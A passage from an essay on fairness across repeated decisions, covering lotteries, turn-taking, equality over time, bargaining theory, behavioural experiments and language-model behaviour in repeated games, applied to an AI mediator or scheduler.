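Vong replied with a variation in which the only buoy is defective and will save whoever gets it, but unpleasantly. B wins it, and then the captain finds a good buoy, throws that one to B, and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain about not getting the buoy he won. Vong concludes that B's claim was only to have his life saved, and that winning the first draw gave him no special claim to a particular buoy.

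Le Blevennec thinks B keeps quiet because he benefited. She reverses the buoys, so that B wins the sound one but the captain throws it to A and gives B the defective one. Both sailors survive, but B might reasonably ask why A got his buoy. She accepts her view's awkward implication that, even if the buoys differ only in colour, B has, strictly speaking, a reason to be given the one he won, though nobody need care if he isn't.

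She therefore adopts Broome's suggestion to Vong that B should stay in the second draw and receive A's chances as well as his own. For each of the three proposals, the table shows each sailor's chance in the second draw after B has won the first, with the chance over both draws in brackets.

| Sailor | Broome's original view, as Vong reads it | Vong | Le Blevennec |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1/6) | 1/4 (1/4) | 0 (1/4) |
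| B | 1/3 (1/6) | 1/4 (1/4) | 1/2 (1/4) |
| C | 1/3 (1/3) | 1/4 (1/4) | 1/4 (1/4) |
| D | 1/3 (1/3) | 1/4 (1/4) | 1/4 (1/4) |

The method also works if the process continues. If B wins again and then E falls in, B takes over the chances of everyone who has lost, so B has a four-fifths chance and E has one fifth. Each of the five sailors then has a one-in-five chance over all three draws.

Le Blevennec's proposal respects B's win and gives everyone the same overall chance, so it looks like the best of the three for a single buoy. It is hard on A, whom she excludes because he has already lost a fair draw for that buoy. But her reason wouldn't apply to a different buoy.

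### When the winner already has the good

In Stormy Seas, the second draw takes place before the captain has thrown the buoy, so B can complain that he won something he may never receive. A mediator, however, usually makes its next decision after the winner has enjoyed the last one. Abby has eaten her treat, and the employee who won the toss has been to the conference. Giving the next place to the colleague who lost doesn't ignore the first result, so Broome's objection to Vong gives the earlier winner no grounds for complaint.

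Vong's distinction helps the loser, because the toss satisfied only her procedural claim. She still hasn't been to a conference, so her benefit claim remains. However, the sailor example is a poor guide to what the winner is still owed. A rescued sailor doesn't need a second buoy, so giving it to someone still in the water would not be compensation. Abby, by contrast, would enjoy a second treat next week as much as she enjoyed this week's.

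The answer depends on what each person has a claim to. In Piller's medical example, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce treatment than an old one if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical attention when they are ill. Similarly, Ben should get the next treat if he and Abby each have a claim to an equal share of the treats, but he should get another toss if they have a fresh and equal claim each week. The choice between these descriptions depends largely on whether fairness concerns each decision or the whole series.

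A mediator that sets its rule before the first round can sometimes satisfy both descriptions.

### Ten tosses or one

Suppose that the mother has a treat to give every week for ten weeks and tosses a new coin each time. The ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Abby wins exactly eight times in 45 of them, nine times in 10 and every time in one, and the same is true of Ben. The chance that one of the children gets at least eight treats is therefore

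2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 10.9%.

When two users settle ten conflicts by fair draws, each wins five only 24.6% of the time. If an AI scheduler did this for a thousand pairs of users, about 109 pairs would end up with a split of eight to two or worse, even though every draw was fair.

Now suppose she tosses once, gives the winner the first treat, and lets the children take turns after that. They get five each. Before the toss, each child also has a half chance of getting the treat in any particular week, since the toss decides who gets the odd weeks and who gets the even ones. Taking turns therefore gives the children the same chance each week as ten separate tosses would, and equal results as well. With an odd number of weeks, the winner of the toss finishes one treat ahead.

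If a predictable order would cause trouble, the mother can put five slips with each child's name into a bag and draw one a week without putting it back. Before the first draw, each child again has an even chance of getting any given week's treat, and each ends up with five. A child who has lost several early draws has a better chance in the later ones because more of that child's slips are left in the bag. This is a form of compensation that doesn't require the mother to decide when someone has lost often enough to deserve it.

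Over a long series of separate tosses, the gap between the children tends to shrink as a share of all the treats but grow in absolute terms, from an average of about 2.5 treats after 10 tosses to about 8 after 100. Expecting later tosses to make up for Ben's bad luck would be the gambler's fallacy, which Chen and colleagues suspected in asylum judges.

Taking turns works this neatly only because the treats are equally valuable every week. Even then, the children may or may not agree to it beforehand. But when taking turns is possible, drawing lots again in every round is no fairer.

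### People who even up the chances twice

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people stick to equal chances once part of the outcome is known. Their 702 participants, at a university in California, divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. Each task had 20 tickets, and the family with the winning one would receive $10. A computer had already given out ten, usually unevenly, and the participant gave out the other ten.

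Suppose the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B. Most participants who had to decide at this point evened up the total by giving two to A and eight to B. In one version of the task, they later learned unexpectedly that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had given out. They didn't learn which one, and they could change their allocation. The computer's tickets were now worthless, and B held eight of the ten that could still win.

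In the four main groups, participants most often evened up the total across all 20 tickets at first, then switched to giving each family five of the remaining ten. They did this in 44.3% of these decisions, and evened up the total and left it alone in only 17.2%. Switching undoes the equality that the first choice created. Family A had eight chances in 20 of winning with a computer ticket, and another five in 20 from the participant's tickets bring its chance to 65%, against 35% for Family B.

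In effect, many participants did what Machina's mother refused to do. To test whether they were giving in to a temptation they would rather have avoided, Andreoni and colleagues gave 72 people the option of ruling out later changes. They ruled out changes 40.6% of the time, kept the opportunity to change 30.2% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't mind. But those who had switched at both of their earlier opportunities kept the opportunity more than half the time and ruled it out only 17% of the time. The people who wanted to commit themselves were mostly those who never switched, perhaps because it saved them from entering their choices twice.

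Another 46 people had to say in advance what should happen if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. In 57% of these plans, they asked for an even split of the remaining tickets. Several participants said they had used the same reasoning both times. Many people seem to follow a simple rule of treating the two families equally in each decision, and don't notice or don't mind how this affects the overall chances.

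Many onlookers may therefore disagree with a mediator that tells a loser "you had your chance", but that doesn't yet show that they want the loser compensated. There was only one prize, and neither family had received it when the participants changed their minds. The participants who switched also ignored the past rather than compensating for it. Family A had already had eight chances to Family B's two, and these participants still gave each family five more. Someone who followed the same rule when the second treat arrived might well toss a new coin.

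### Should last time's winner be allowed to enter again?

Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, studied a case closer to the second treat. They asked 261 people, mostly students, to consider two raffles held one after the other among the same ten people, each with a $50 prize. Respondents said whether the winner of the first raffle should be allowed into the second, answering once as if they were one of the ten players and once as an outsider. As players, 78% wanted to exclude the earlier winner, and as outsiders 75% did.

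On average, a player wins $10 under either rule, and even the chances of each result are not very different.

| A player's total winnings | Earlier winner stays in | Earlier winner excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 80% |
| $50 | 18% | 20% |
| $100 | 1% | 0% |

Some respondents may have answered out of self-interest, since any one player will probably lose the first raffle and then has a better chance in the second if the winner is excluded. But outsiders, who had nothing to gain, gave nearly the same answers. Of those who chose exclusion, 71 out of 195 gave fairness as a reason when answering as outsiders, compared with 25 out of 204 when answering as players. Most of the others mentioned better odds or a better spread of the chances.

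The prizes were imaginary, and respondents had to choose one rule or the other. An earlier pilot survey by Huesch and Brady let 45 business students say they were indifferent, and support for exclusion was lower, at 67% for players and 53% for outsiders. So the figure of about three quarters probably includes some people who didn't much care.

The two experiments are compatible if people consider what others have already received but ignore past chances that gave them nothing. In that case, Abby's treat would count against her next week, and Ben's lost toss would not count against him. However, the experiments used different participants and questions, and neither was designed to test this.

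With ten players, excluding the winner is also a fairly weak form of compensation, because it raises each loser's chance in the second raffle only from one in ten to one in nine. With two players, the same rule gives the loser the second prize outright, but Huesch and Brady didn't ask about that case. They also left for future research whether someone drawn for an unpleasant task should be excused from the next draw. That case would be closer to the situation of colleagues who share late-evening calls.

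## Whether each decision or the whole series must be fair

If the calls alternate between the London and Sydney times, somebody is up late every week, but over any two-week period all five colleagues do equally well. Under premise 3 of the argument for compensation, that fairness depends on the whole series, this arrangement is fair. Someone who thinks each call must be fair by itself will object to every call.

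### Whole lives and single moments

Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about people's lives. Most egalitarians have compared whole lives. Thomas Nagel thought equality concerned the quality of lives "as a whole, from birth to death" (quoted in Galanis and Veneziani, 2017, *Equality of when?*). On this view, called *complete-lives equality*, a poor student has no complaint against a rich surgeon if the student will be just as rich later and the surgeon was once just as poor.

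*Relational and Distributive Equality* (Cass, 2023) gives the usual reasons for judging fairness over a whole life. People who work harder or choose differently may fairly have more at a given moment, and we can only see that by looking at a longer period. A person also stays the same person throughout life, and any shorter period seems arbitrary.

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected in 1989 that complete-lives equality allows people to treat each other terribly as long as they change places. Cass gives a version in which two castes swap places every twenty years, so each spends half its time dominating the other. Members of both castes may have equally good lives in total, but they hardly live as equals.

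McKerlie suggested comparing people with their contemporaries at each time instead. This *moment-by-moment equality* doesn't allow a later advantage to make up for an earlier disadvantage, so it gives no support to compensation. Oddly, it also treats alternating the time of the weekly call as no more equal than letting London win every week. The gap between the offices is 5 points whichever time the assistant chooses, so the weekly gaps add up to 50 after ten weeks in both cases, even though Sydney loses every week in the second. Galanis and Veneziani find the same problem with whole lives. On the usual ways of adding up inequality, swapping places halfway through is as bad as one person being worse off from beginning to end.

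Suppose the colleagues could also meet at 8 p.m. in London, which is 7 a.m. in Sydney, and everyone rates that slot 4. If only moment-by-moment equality mattered, they should choose this slot every week, because it leaves no gap between their ratings. But taking turns would give each of them an average of 5.5, so all five would lose an average of 1.5 points a week to avoid an inequality that would reverse the following week.

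The swapping castes still show that some losses can't be compensated later. Cass imagines scoring from 0 to 5 how far someone can run their own life, where 0 means they lack even the basic conditions for it. Someone who scores 2 for half their life and 3 for the other half has the same total as someone who scores 5 and then 0, but the good half of the second life doesn't seem to make up for the bad half. Cass contrasts the castes with two flatmates who agree that one will do all the housework this year and the other next year. Neither flatmate dominates the other, and the arrangement may save them both time.

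A late call is much more like the housework than like belonging to the lower caste. Heating in January is different, because an extra-warm bedroom next week does little for a housemate who froze this week. A mediator should therefore make sure everyone gets what they need in every round, and even out the rest over the series.

### Priority for whoever is worse off

*Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel 1997) argues that if the objections to complete-lives equality trouble us, we should explain our concern with the *priority view* rather than with any form of equality. On the priority view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This is a claim about the moral value of a benefit, which is separate from the fact that a tenth biscuit gives less pleasure than the first.

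Priority does not help Sydney if the assistant applies it one week at a time. The London time leaves two people with a rating of 3, compared with three people for the Sydney time. The assistant will therefore choose the London time, however much extra weight it gives to people with a rating of 3.

The result changes if the assistant applies priority to running totals. Suppose it takes the square root of each person's total, so that extra points count for less when someone already has more, and each week picks the slot with the largest sum of square roots. London wins the first six weeks, leaving each person in London with 48 points and each person in Sydney with 18. In week seven, the London time would give 3√56 + 2√21 ≈ 31.615 and the Sydney time 3√51 + 2√26 ≈ 31.622, so Sydney wins. With logarithms, which give stronger priority to low totals, Sydney first wins in week two. So someone who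 believes in priority and wants to help Sydney still needs something like premise 3, and must also say how strong the priority is.

Priority for the worse off also gives a different reason for helping the loser, because it depends on how well people's lives are going. Someone who has lost ten votes about the time of a call may still have a much better life than the people who won. If one of the London colleagues is seriously ill, priority could favour her even though the call has always been at the time she wanted.

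Some versions of the priority view that Kappel considers look only forward, favouring whoever will be worse off from now on. In week eleven, when the totals are 80 and 30, a forward-looking assistant might start alternating whom the calls favour and leave the 50-point gap in place. An assistant that judged the whole series would give Sydney the next ten calls, after which everyone would have 110. A record in which old losses gradually fade, covered in a later section, falls between the two. Kappel warns that a forward-looking rule may be hard to turn into a policy because its aims keep changing.

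### Which decisions belong to the same series

If a whole life is too long a period for a scheduler to judge fairness over, and a week is too short, it needs another way to decide which decisions to count together. It can group them by the claims at stake. The ten calls belong to one series because each draws on the same equal claim to a free evening. A dispute over who broke the office printer does not draw on that claim, so it belongs to a different series even if it involves the same five people.

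An assistant that only compares totals runs into trouble when someone new joins the series. Suppose Mei joins the London office in week eleven. Her total is 0, while her London colleagues have 80 and her Sydney colleagues have 30. An assistant that always helps whoever has the lowest total will keep the call at the London time for another six weeks, until Mei and the Sydney colleagues all have 48. It will do this even though Mei has lost nothing and the people in Sydney have already stayed up late ten times.

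The assistant can avoid this mistake by recording each person's losses only from the rounds they took part in. Mei then starts level, and the Sydney colleagues are still behind. But compensating them with better meeting times will keep Mei up late too, although she gained nothing from the first ten weeks, because no slot inconveniences only her London colleagues. The company might do better to pay the Sydney colleagues for some of their lost evenings.

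Another approach is to compare people at the same stage, such as childhood with childhood or old age with old age. Galanis and Veneziani favour this as the ideal, though they don't think it always measures existing inequality well. An office could follow it by giving everyone the late calls in their first year. A newcomer would then do no worse than the veterans did when they were new, but this works only while new people keep arriving.

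People may also leave before the calls even out. A London colleague who resigns after ten weeks of convenient calls never has to take the inconvenient ones, and a Sydney colleague who resigns then never gets the convenient ones. If the two times alternate from call to call, nobody is ever more than one call ahead, so a resignation leaves an imbalance of at most one call. If the offices swap every ten weeks, the imbalance can reach ten calls. Someone who judges the whole series can be indifferent between these schedules when everyone is sure to stay, but otherwise has good reason to even things out quickly.

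The decision is hardest when the parties also deal with each other on other matters. Perhaps the London office covers every weekend shift, and its staff see the convenient call times as a fair return. An assistant that knows only about the calls would compensate Sydney and upset a balance that everybody had accepted. If a manager has already paid the Sydney staff a bonus for their late evenings, scheduling the next ten calls to suit them would compensate them twice.

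McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, argues that equality and priority can reasonably apply to one dimension of people's lives, or to people at particular times, though he finds this easier to defend for priority. If he is right, an assistant need not weigh the two offices' whole history before it evens out the calls. But it should ask whether the offices already have an arrangement for the calls.

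### Ten machine hours a week

Another reason to judge the whole series, from bargaining theory, is that insisting on fairness every week can leave everybody worse off. Suppose P and Q share a machine with ten free hours a week. This week each hour is worth 1 to P and 3 to Q, and next week those values will be reversed. If they can't agree, neither gets any hours.

The best-known rule for such problems, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If P gets h hours this week, P gains h and Q gains 3(10 − h), so the product is 3h(10 − h), which is largest when h is 5. They split the hours equally, so P gains 5 and Q gains 15. Next week, another equal split reverses the gains, so each finishes with 20. If Q had taken all of this week's hours and P all of next week's, each would have finished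 with 30.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes several other rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The egalitarian rule gives the parties the largest equal gains possible, and the utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the largest total gain. The table shows what P and Q each end up with over the two weeks.

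| Rule | Applied to each week separately | Applied to both weeks together |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 20 | 30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 20 | 30 |
| Egalitarian | 15 | 30 |
| Utilitarian | 30 | 30 |

The egalitarian rule, the strictest about equality, does worst when the mediator applies it week by week. To equalize this week's gains, the mediator has to give P seven and a half hours that P hardly values, and next week it does the same for Q.

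P and Q can reach 30 each only if the mediator compensates P for going without this week by giving it priority next week. If the mediator gave Q all of this week's hours and then applied Nash's rule next week without regard to this week, P would finish with 15 and Q with 35. P would have done better to insist on half the hours from the start.

The utilitarian rule gives P and Q 30 each without any record of the past, but only because the two weeks happen to mirror each other. If every hour were worth 1 to P and 3 to Q in both weeks, the rule would give Q every hour, just as adding up the ratings gives London every call.

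### Bargaining in steps

If the parties settle things a bit at a time, they might hope to end up where they would have ended up by settling everything at once. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, made this a formal requirement. As Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, it concerns a small set of possible agreements S that lies inside a larger set T. Let d be what the parties get if they never agree, and F the rule. The requirement is that

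F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

The parties may solve the small problem first and use its solution as their fallback while they solve the large one, and this must not change the final result.

Nash's rule fails the test. Suppose this week is as before, but next week the machine has forty free hours, each worth 1 to both parties. If P and Q bargain over both weeks at once, Nash's rule gives each of them a total value of 35. Q gets all ten hours this week and five next week, and P gets the other thirty-five hours next week.

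Now suppose they first settle this week by itself, which gives P 5 and Q 15, and then bargain over both weeks with those figures to fall back on. The most they can share is still 70, so they have another 50 to divide, and Nash's rule gives each of them half. P finishes with 30 and Q with 40. Q keeps its full 10-point lead only because they settled this week first.

Dividing the gains equally passes the test, because settling this week first gives each party 7.5, the remaining 55 gives each another 27.5, and both finish with the same 35 as before. Kalai showed that, given some other standard conditions, the only rules that meet his requirement are the *proportional* ones, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian rule is the proportional rule with a one-to-one ratio. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that only the egalitarian rule and a form of the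 utilitarian rule meet a weaker version of the requirement, again given other conditions.

This doesn't contradict the table, where equal gains produced 15 each when applied week by week and 30 when applied to both weeks. In Kalai's second step, P and Q can still redistribute this week's hours, which they can't do once someone has used them.

*Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies bargaining in many small steps, such as when partners divide their profits every quarter. At each stage, the partners can choose any way of sharing all the profit made so far, including the part they have already discussed. The paper uses a weaker consistency condition than Kalai's. It requires only that, for a given order of business, restarting from any agreement along the way leads to the same later agreements, whereas Kalai's requires the same result whichever small problem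 comes first.

A mediator can redistribute profits that are still in the bank, but once evenings or machine hours have been used, it can only make up for them in later rounds. It can still use Kalai's requirement to set its target, which is the result the parties would have reached by bargaining over the whole series, but there may no longer be enough hours left to reach it. That is a good reason for a mediator to consider the series before the first round, instead of waiting until a party has fallen behind.

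### Judging before or after the facts are known

Suppose instead that P and Q have the machine for only one week, and a coin toss decides whether the hours are worth 1 to P and 3 to Q or the reverse. The mediator can apply its rule after the toss, or it can apply the rule beforehand by choosing a plan for each outcome and judging the plans by what each party can expect on average.

An egalitarian mediator that decides before the coin toss plans to give all ten hours to whoever turns out to value them more. Each party has a 50% chance of gaining 30, so each can expect 15. If the mediator decides after the toss, it divides the hours so that each party gains 7.5, however the coin lands. A utilitarian mediator gives all the hours to whoever values them more, whether it decides before or after the toss.

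Myerson (1981) proved two theorems about this in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. Both assume that the rule never passes over an option that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The first adds a *linearity* condition, which for two equally likely problems S and T is

F(½S + ½T) = ½F(S) + ½F(T).

The left side is what the parties can expect if the mediator judges before it knows which problem they will face, and the right side is what they can expect if it judges afterwards. Myerson showed that only utilitarian rules always make the two equal. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) calls this property "time independence".

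The second theorem replaces linearity with *concavity*, which means that judging early may leave a party better off on average but never worse off. It also requires that removing options the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy all these conditions. Nash's rule satisfies the others, so it must violate concavity, and in some problems judging early leaves a party worse off on average.

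A utilitarian mediator can therefore avoid the question of timing, but it ignores who keeps losing. If a mediator cares about equality, it has to decide when to judge it, and the egalitarian rule gives both parties a reason to prefer that it judge early.

But the coin toss makes the parties equal only in their chances. Once it lands, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so the loser could complain much as Ben did about the treat. In the two-week example, both weeks happen and each party ends up with 30. The case for judging the whole is therefore stronger for a series than for a gamble, as long as the parties can rely on the second week taking place.

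### People who equalise the wrong thing

Most people probably don't work out totals before deciding what is fair. *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2018) reports experiments with over 3,300 people in which the total was easy to work out. In the main version, 400 people recruited online decided how to reduce the pay of two others. The pay came in small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. The decision-maker always had to take away 80 cents, either 40 from each person or 60 from one and 20 from the other. Sometimes it had to be in small tokens and sometimes in large ones.

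In one case, the first person had 140 small tokens and 70 large ones, and the second had 100 small and 70 large. This put the first person 40 cents ahead, and taking 60 cents from the first and 20 from the second would leave them with equal pay. When the decision was about small tokens, this option also left them with equal numbers of small tokens, and 66% chose it. Only 47% chose it when the decision was about large tokens, because it then left them with unequal numbers of large ones. Another 47% took the same number of large tokens from each person, which kept those tokens equal but left the first person 40 cents ahead.

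In other cases, the two people began with equal pay but different mixtures of tokens. Taking 40 cents from each would have kept their pay equal. In 28 to 29% of these decisions, the person deciding instead equalised the kind of token they were dealing with, which created a 40-cent gap in pay. Across the main version, people put equal tokens ahead of equal pay in 28 to 48% of the decisions where they had to choose. The higher figures come from cases where taking the same from each person also kept the tokens equal, so some of those people may simply have liked an even split.

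The effect remained when Exley and Kessler ran a later version of the experiment with only people who could correctly convert tokens into money, so poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain it. It was larger among those who passed two attention checks. In other versions, which used time and money, people were more likely to equalise time alone than money alone. That may matter for a mediator dividing up late evenings. In the published version of the paper, *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2024) found similar behaviour in decisions about taxes and workers' pay.

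Many people evidently judge fairness one piece at a time, which someone who rejects premise 3 could take as support. However, nobody has a reason to care about small tokens in themselves. The same people, facing the same two recipients and the same possible payments, chose differently depending on which token the question mentioned. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this, and Exley and Kessler suggest that people may be simplifying the decision by applying fairness to whatever they can control. The participants in the Kenyan lottery experiment who split the last ten tickets evenly, regardless of what had happened before, may have been doing the same.

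The experiments are therefore better evidence that people lose sight of the total than that they think it doesn't matter. A follow-up could show participants their two conflicting choices and ask which they would keep. If most kept the one that equalised pay, that would favour judging fairness over the whole series, though only by analogy, because the tokens were two parts of a single payment and not two rounds. Weeks can also matter in a way that tokens don't, because a housemate who goes without heating is cold that week even if later decisions compensate for it.

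People who look only at this week's call may well think an assistant is unfair to London when it picks the Sydney time. The assistant can make that mistake less likely by showing the ten earlier calls next to the two slots.

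## What the parties would agree to beforehand

A London colleague might accept from the ten earlier calls that Sydney has had a bad run, and still ask who gave the assistant the right to even things out. Premise 5 of the argument for compensation is that the mediator has this right. Announcing a rule in advance answers the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't mean anyone has accepted the rule. An employer can impose a rule on its staff, just as it sets office hours. Housemates and business partners have no common boss, so their mediator needs their agreement. They are more likely to agree before they know who will lose.

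### Insurance against losing

Suppose a mediator will hand out two prizes, each worth 1, and P and Q must choose the rule it follows. It could toss a fair coin for each prize, or toss only for the first and give the second to the loser. Each party wins one prize on average under either rule.

A party that cares only about its average has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. But a first prize often matters more to people than a second, and economists can represent this by taking the square root of a party's total as its utility. With two separate tosses, a party ends up with nothing a quarter of the time, one prize half the time and both prizes a quarter of the time. Its expected utility is

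¼ × √0 + ½ × √1 + ¼ × √2 ≈ 0.85.

If the loser gets the second prize, each party is sure of one prize and has a utility of √1 = 1, so both prefer the rule that compensates the loser. The two tosses are only as good as a guaranteed 0.73 of a prize, whose square root is also about 0.85, so each party would give up to 0.27 of a prize to have this rule. The rule works like insurance, because the winner of the first prize gives up a chance at the second so that the loser is sure to get it.

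This insurance is worth much less when there are many independent losses. With ten separate tosses for ten prizes, a party would give up less than 3% of the five prizes it expects, because good and bad luck mostly even out. If one toss decided all ten prizes, it would give up half. The parties therefore have most reason to insure against losing every time, as the Sydney colleagues do.

However, compensating Sydney lowers the average total, because the London time suits more people. Imagine that the five colleagues choose a rule for ten calls before they learn which three of them will work in London. If every call is at the London time, each has a 60% chance of 80 points and a 40% chance of 30, which averages 60. If the two times alternate, each is sure of 55. With square-root utility, they would give Sydney only one call in ten. With logarithmic utility, which makes them more cautious, they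 would give it three. They would choose equal turns only if they were a good deal more cautious still. So the insurance argument supports some compensation for Sydney, but how much depends on how strongly people dislike the risk of a low total.

The real colleagues already know where they work, so those in London would be agreeing to insure against a loss they can't suffer. If they would have agreed to the rule without knowing this, that is a reason to think it fair, but it gives a mediator less authority than an actual agreement would. Similarly, a homeowner who would have bought fire insurance, but didn't, owes no premium. The Sydney colleagues could also object that nobody asked them to accept majority rule. A mediator has more authority to apply a rule if it asks the parties to agree at the start, while each of them can still imagine losing.

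### When a party will wait its turn

Even a rule that everyone accepted may not last once a party starts losing. A mediator with binding powers can hold the parties to it. If the mediator can only make proposals, or there is no mediator, the rule will last only if each party finds it worthwhile to wait.

Suppose P and Q take turns with something that is worth 10 a round to whoever has it and nothing to the other. In any round, either party can start a contest over it instead of waiting for its turn. They then never cooperate again, and each gets 4 in that round and every later one. A party's patience, δ, is the factor by which it multiplies a benefit for each round it must wait. If δ is 0.8, a benefit of 10 in the next round is worth 8 now.

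A party that waits gets nothing this round, 10 in the next, nothing in the one after that, and so on. This is worth

10δ + 10δ³ + 10δ⁵ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ²).

A contest is worth

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ², which equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), shows that waiting is at least as good when 10δ ≥ 4(1 + δ), or δ ≥ 2/3. The party whose turn it is never wants a contest, because it gets its 10 straight away.

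Turn-taking can last without anyone to enforce it when δ is 0.8, because waiting is worth 22.2 and a contest 20, but not when δ is 0.5, because waiting is then worth 6.7 and a contest 8. The parties must be more patient if turns are longer. If each party keeps its turn for ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.96, which is another reason for the two offices to alternate every week instead of every ten weeks.

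The parties must also expect to go on dealing with each other. If each round has only a 70% chance of being followed by another, even a party with a δ of 0.95 behaves as if its δ were 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is slightly too low. And if everyone knows which round is the last, the party due to wait in that round gains nothing by waiting and will start a contest. Knowing this, the party due to wait in the round before has no reason to wait either, and so on back to the first round.

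Real players don't always reason this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth. If people send AI agents to bargain for them, how long an agreement lasts may depend on which model each side uses.

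### What a mediator's record adds

In the game above, P and Q always know whose turn it is. Housemates who share a car often don't, particularly after one of them has been away. Suppose that in each round P and Q disagree about whose turn it is with probability ε, and end up in a contest by mistake. The condition for waiting becomes (1 − ε)δ ≥ 2/3, because waiting is worth less when the next turn is less likely to arrive. A 10% chance of a mix-up therefore raises the patience they need from 0.67 to 0.74.

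A mediator that keeps a record both parties trust can prevent these mix-ups. It can also tell them whether someone took an extra turn by mistake or on purpose, so one error doesn't have to end the arrangement for good. The record can be a list of names if all turns are worth the same, or a balance of credits (explained in a later section) if they aren't.

People can sometimes take turns without a mediator. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two people repeatedly competed for the better of two rewards and got nothing if they both went for the same one. They took turns much more often when they could see each other moving towards a reward before either had committed to it, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

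Papadopoulos and colleagues' own simulations used simple programs that learned by trial and error, without a coordinator. Only one program at a time could take the full prize. Their total rewards often scored above 0.9 on a fairness scale that runs up to 1, yet they took turns less regularly than programs that moved at random. Letting them remember earlier play didn't reliably help. These programs are far simpler than people or language models, so their failure is weak evidence of what housemates would do. But it means a mediator can't infer turn-taking from roughly equal totals.

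### A fair order for parties who dislike waiting

Strict alternation slightly favours whoever goes first. With δ at 0.8, the first party's turns are worth 27.8 and the second's 22.2. A mediator could toss a coin for the first turn, or make up the difference by changing the order. If both parties are equally patient, it can give each turn to whoever has had less value so far, discounting later turns. With δ at 0.8, the order begins P, Q, Q, P, Q, P, P, Q, and over an endless series each party gets exactly half the value.

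This simple method can fail when some parties are more patient than others. In *Patience ensures fairness*, Brandl and Mackenzie (2026) proved that a fair order still exists if everyone is patient enough. An order is fair if each of the n parties considers its own turns to be worth at least 1/n of the total. If the parties discount at a constant rate, a δ of at least (2n − 3)/(2n − 2) for every party is enough, which is 1/2 for two parties, 3/4 for three and 7/8 for five. The threshold for two parties can't be lower, because if both have a δ below 1/2, the first turn is worth more than all the later ones together, and whoever misses it gets less than half.

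The theorem doesn't guarantee that the parties will keep to the order. In the game with contests, if δ is 0.8 and P goes first, the exactly equal order gives P its most valuable turn in the first round. By the second round, P's remaining turns are worth only 18.75, compared with 20 for a contest, so P would break the agreement after its first turn. To prevent this, δ would have to be at least 5/6. Strict alternation is less equal but only requires δ to be at least 2/3, so parties with a δ of 0.8 could keep to it by themselves but would need a binding mediator for the exactly equal one.

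### Language models in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, a standard game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. In one common version, if both choose the same outing, the player who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. A pair that alternates between the two outings gets 85 each over ten rounds, and people who play repeatedly tend to settle into this pattern.

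GPT-4 did not take turns when it was tested. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) paired it with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so the two failed to coordinate whenever the program chose the other option. With the payoffs above, GPT-4 would earn 50 over ten rounds this way, compared with 85 if it followed the program's pattern, so its choices were worse even for itself.

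The pattern itself was not too hard for GPT-4. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it was only watching the game. When they had it predict before choosing its own move, it began to alternate in the sixth round.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents GPT-4's stubbornness as the finding for this game, but later models' behavior has varied. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues found that pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose the same option almost every time by the tenth round, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B agents mostly failed to. In a companion study, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents coordinated less well overall when they could send each other messages than when they could not.

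A pair can choose the same option every time without taking turns, by always going to one player's favourite outing, much as the London time wins every week. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models over 50 rounds. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the pairs that coordinated chose player A's favourite in nearly every round, possibly because the instructions listed it first. When the models could reason, player B began insisting on its own favourite, and the pairs coordinated less often. Affonso's 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 for coordination across several games, including this one, but a pair can get a perfect score in this game without taking turns.

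Some models alternate even when taking turns has no benefit. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched options at every opportunity across four games. They did so even in a game where both players do best by sticking to one option, so the switching can't have been a way to share the benefits.

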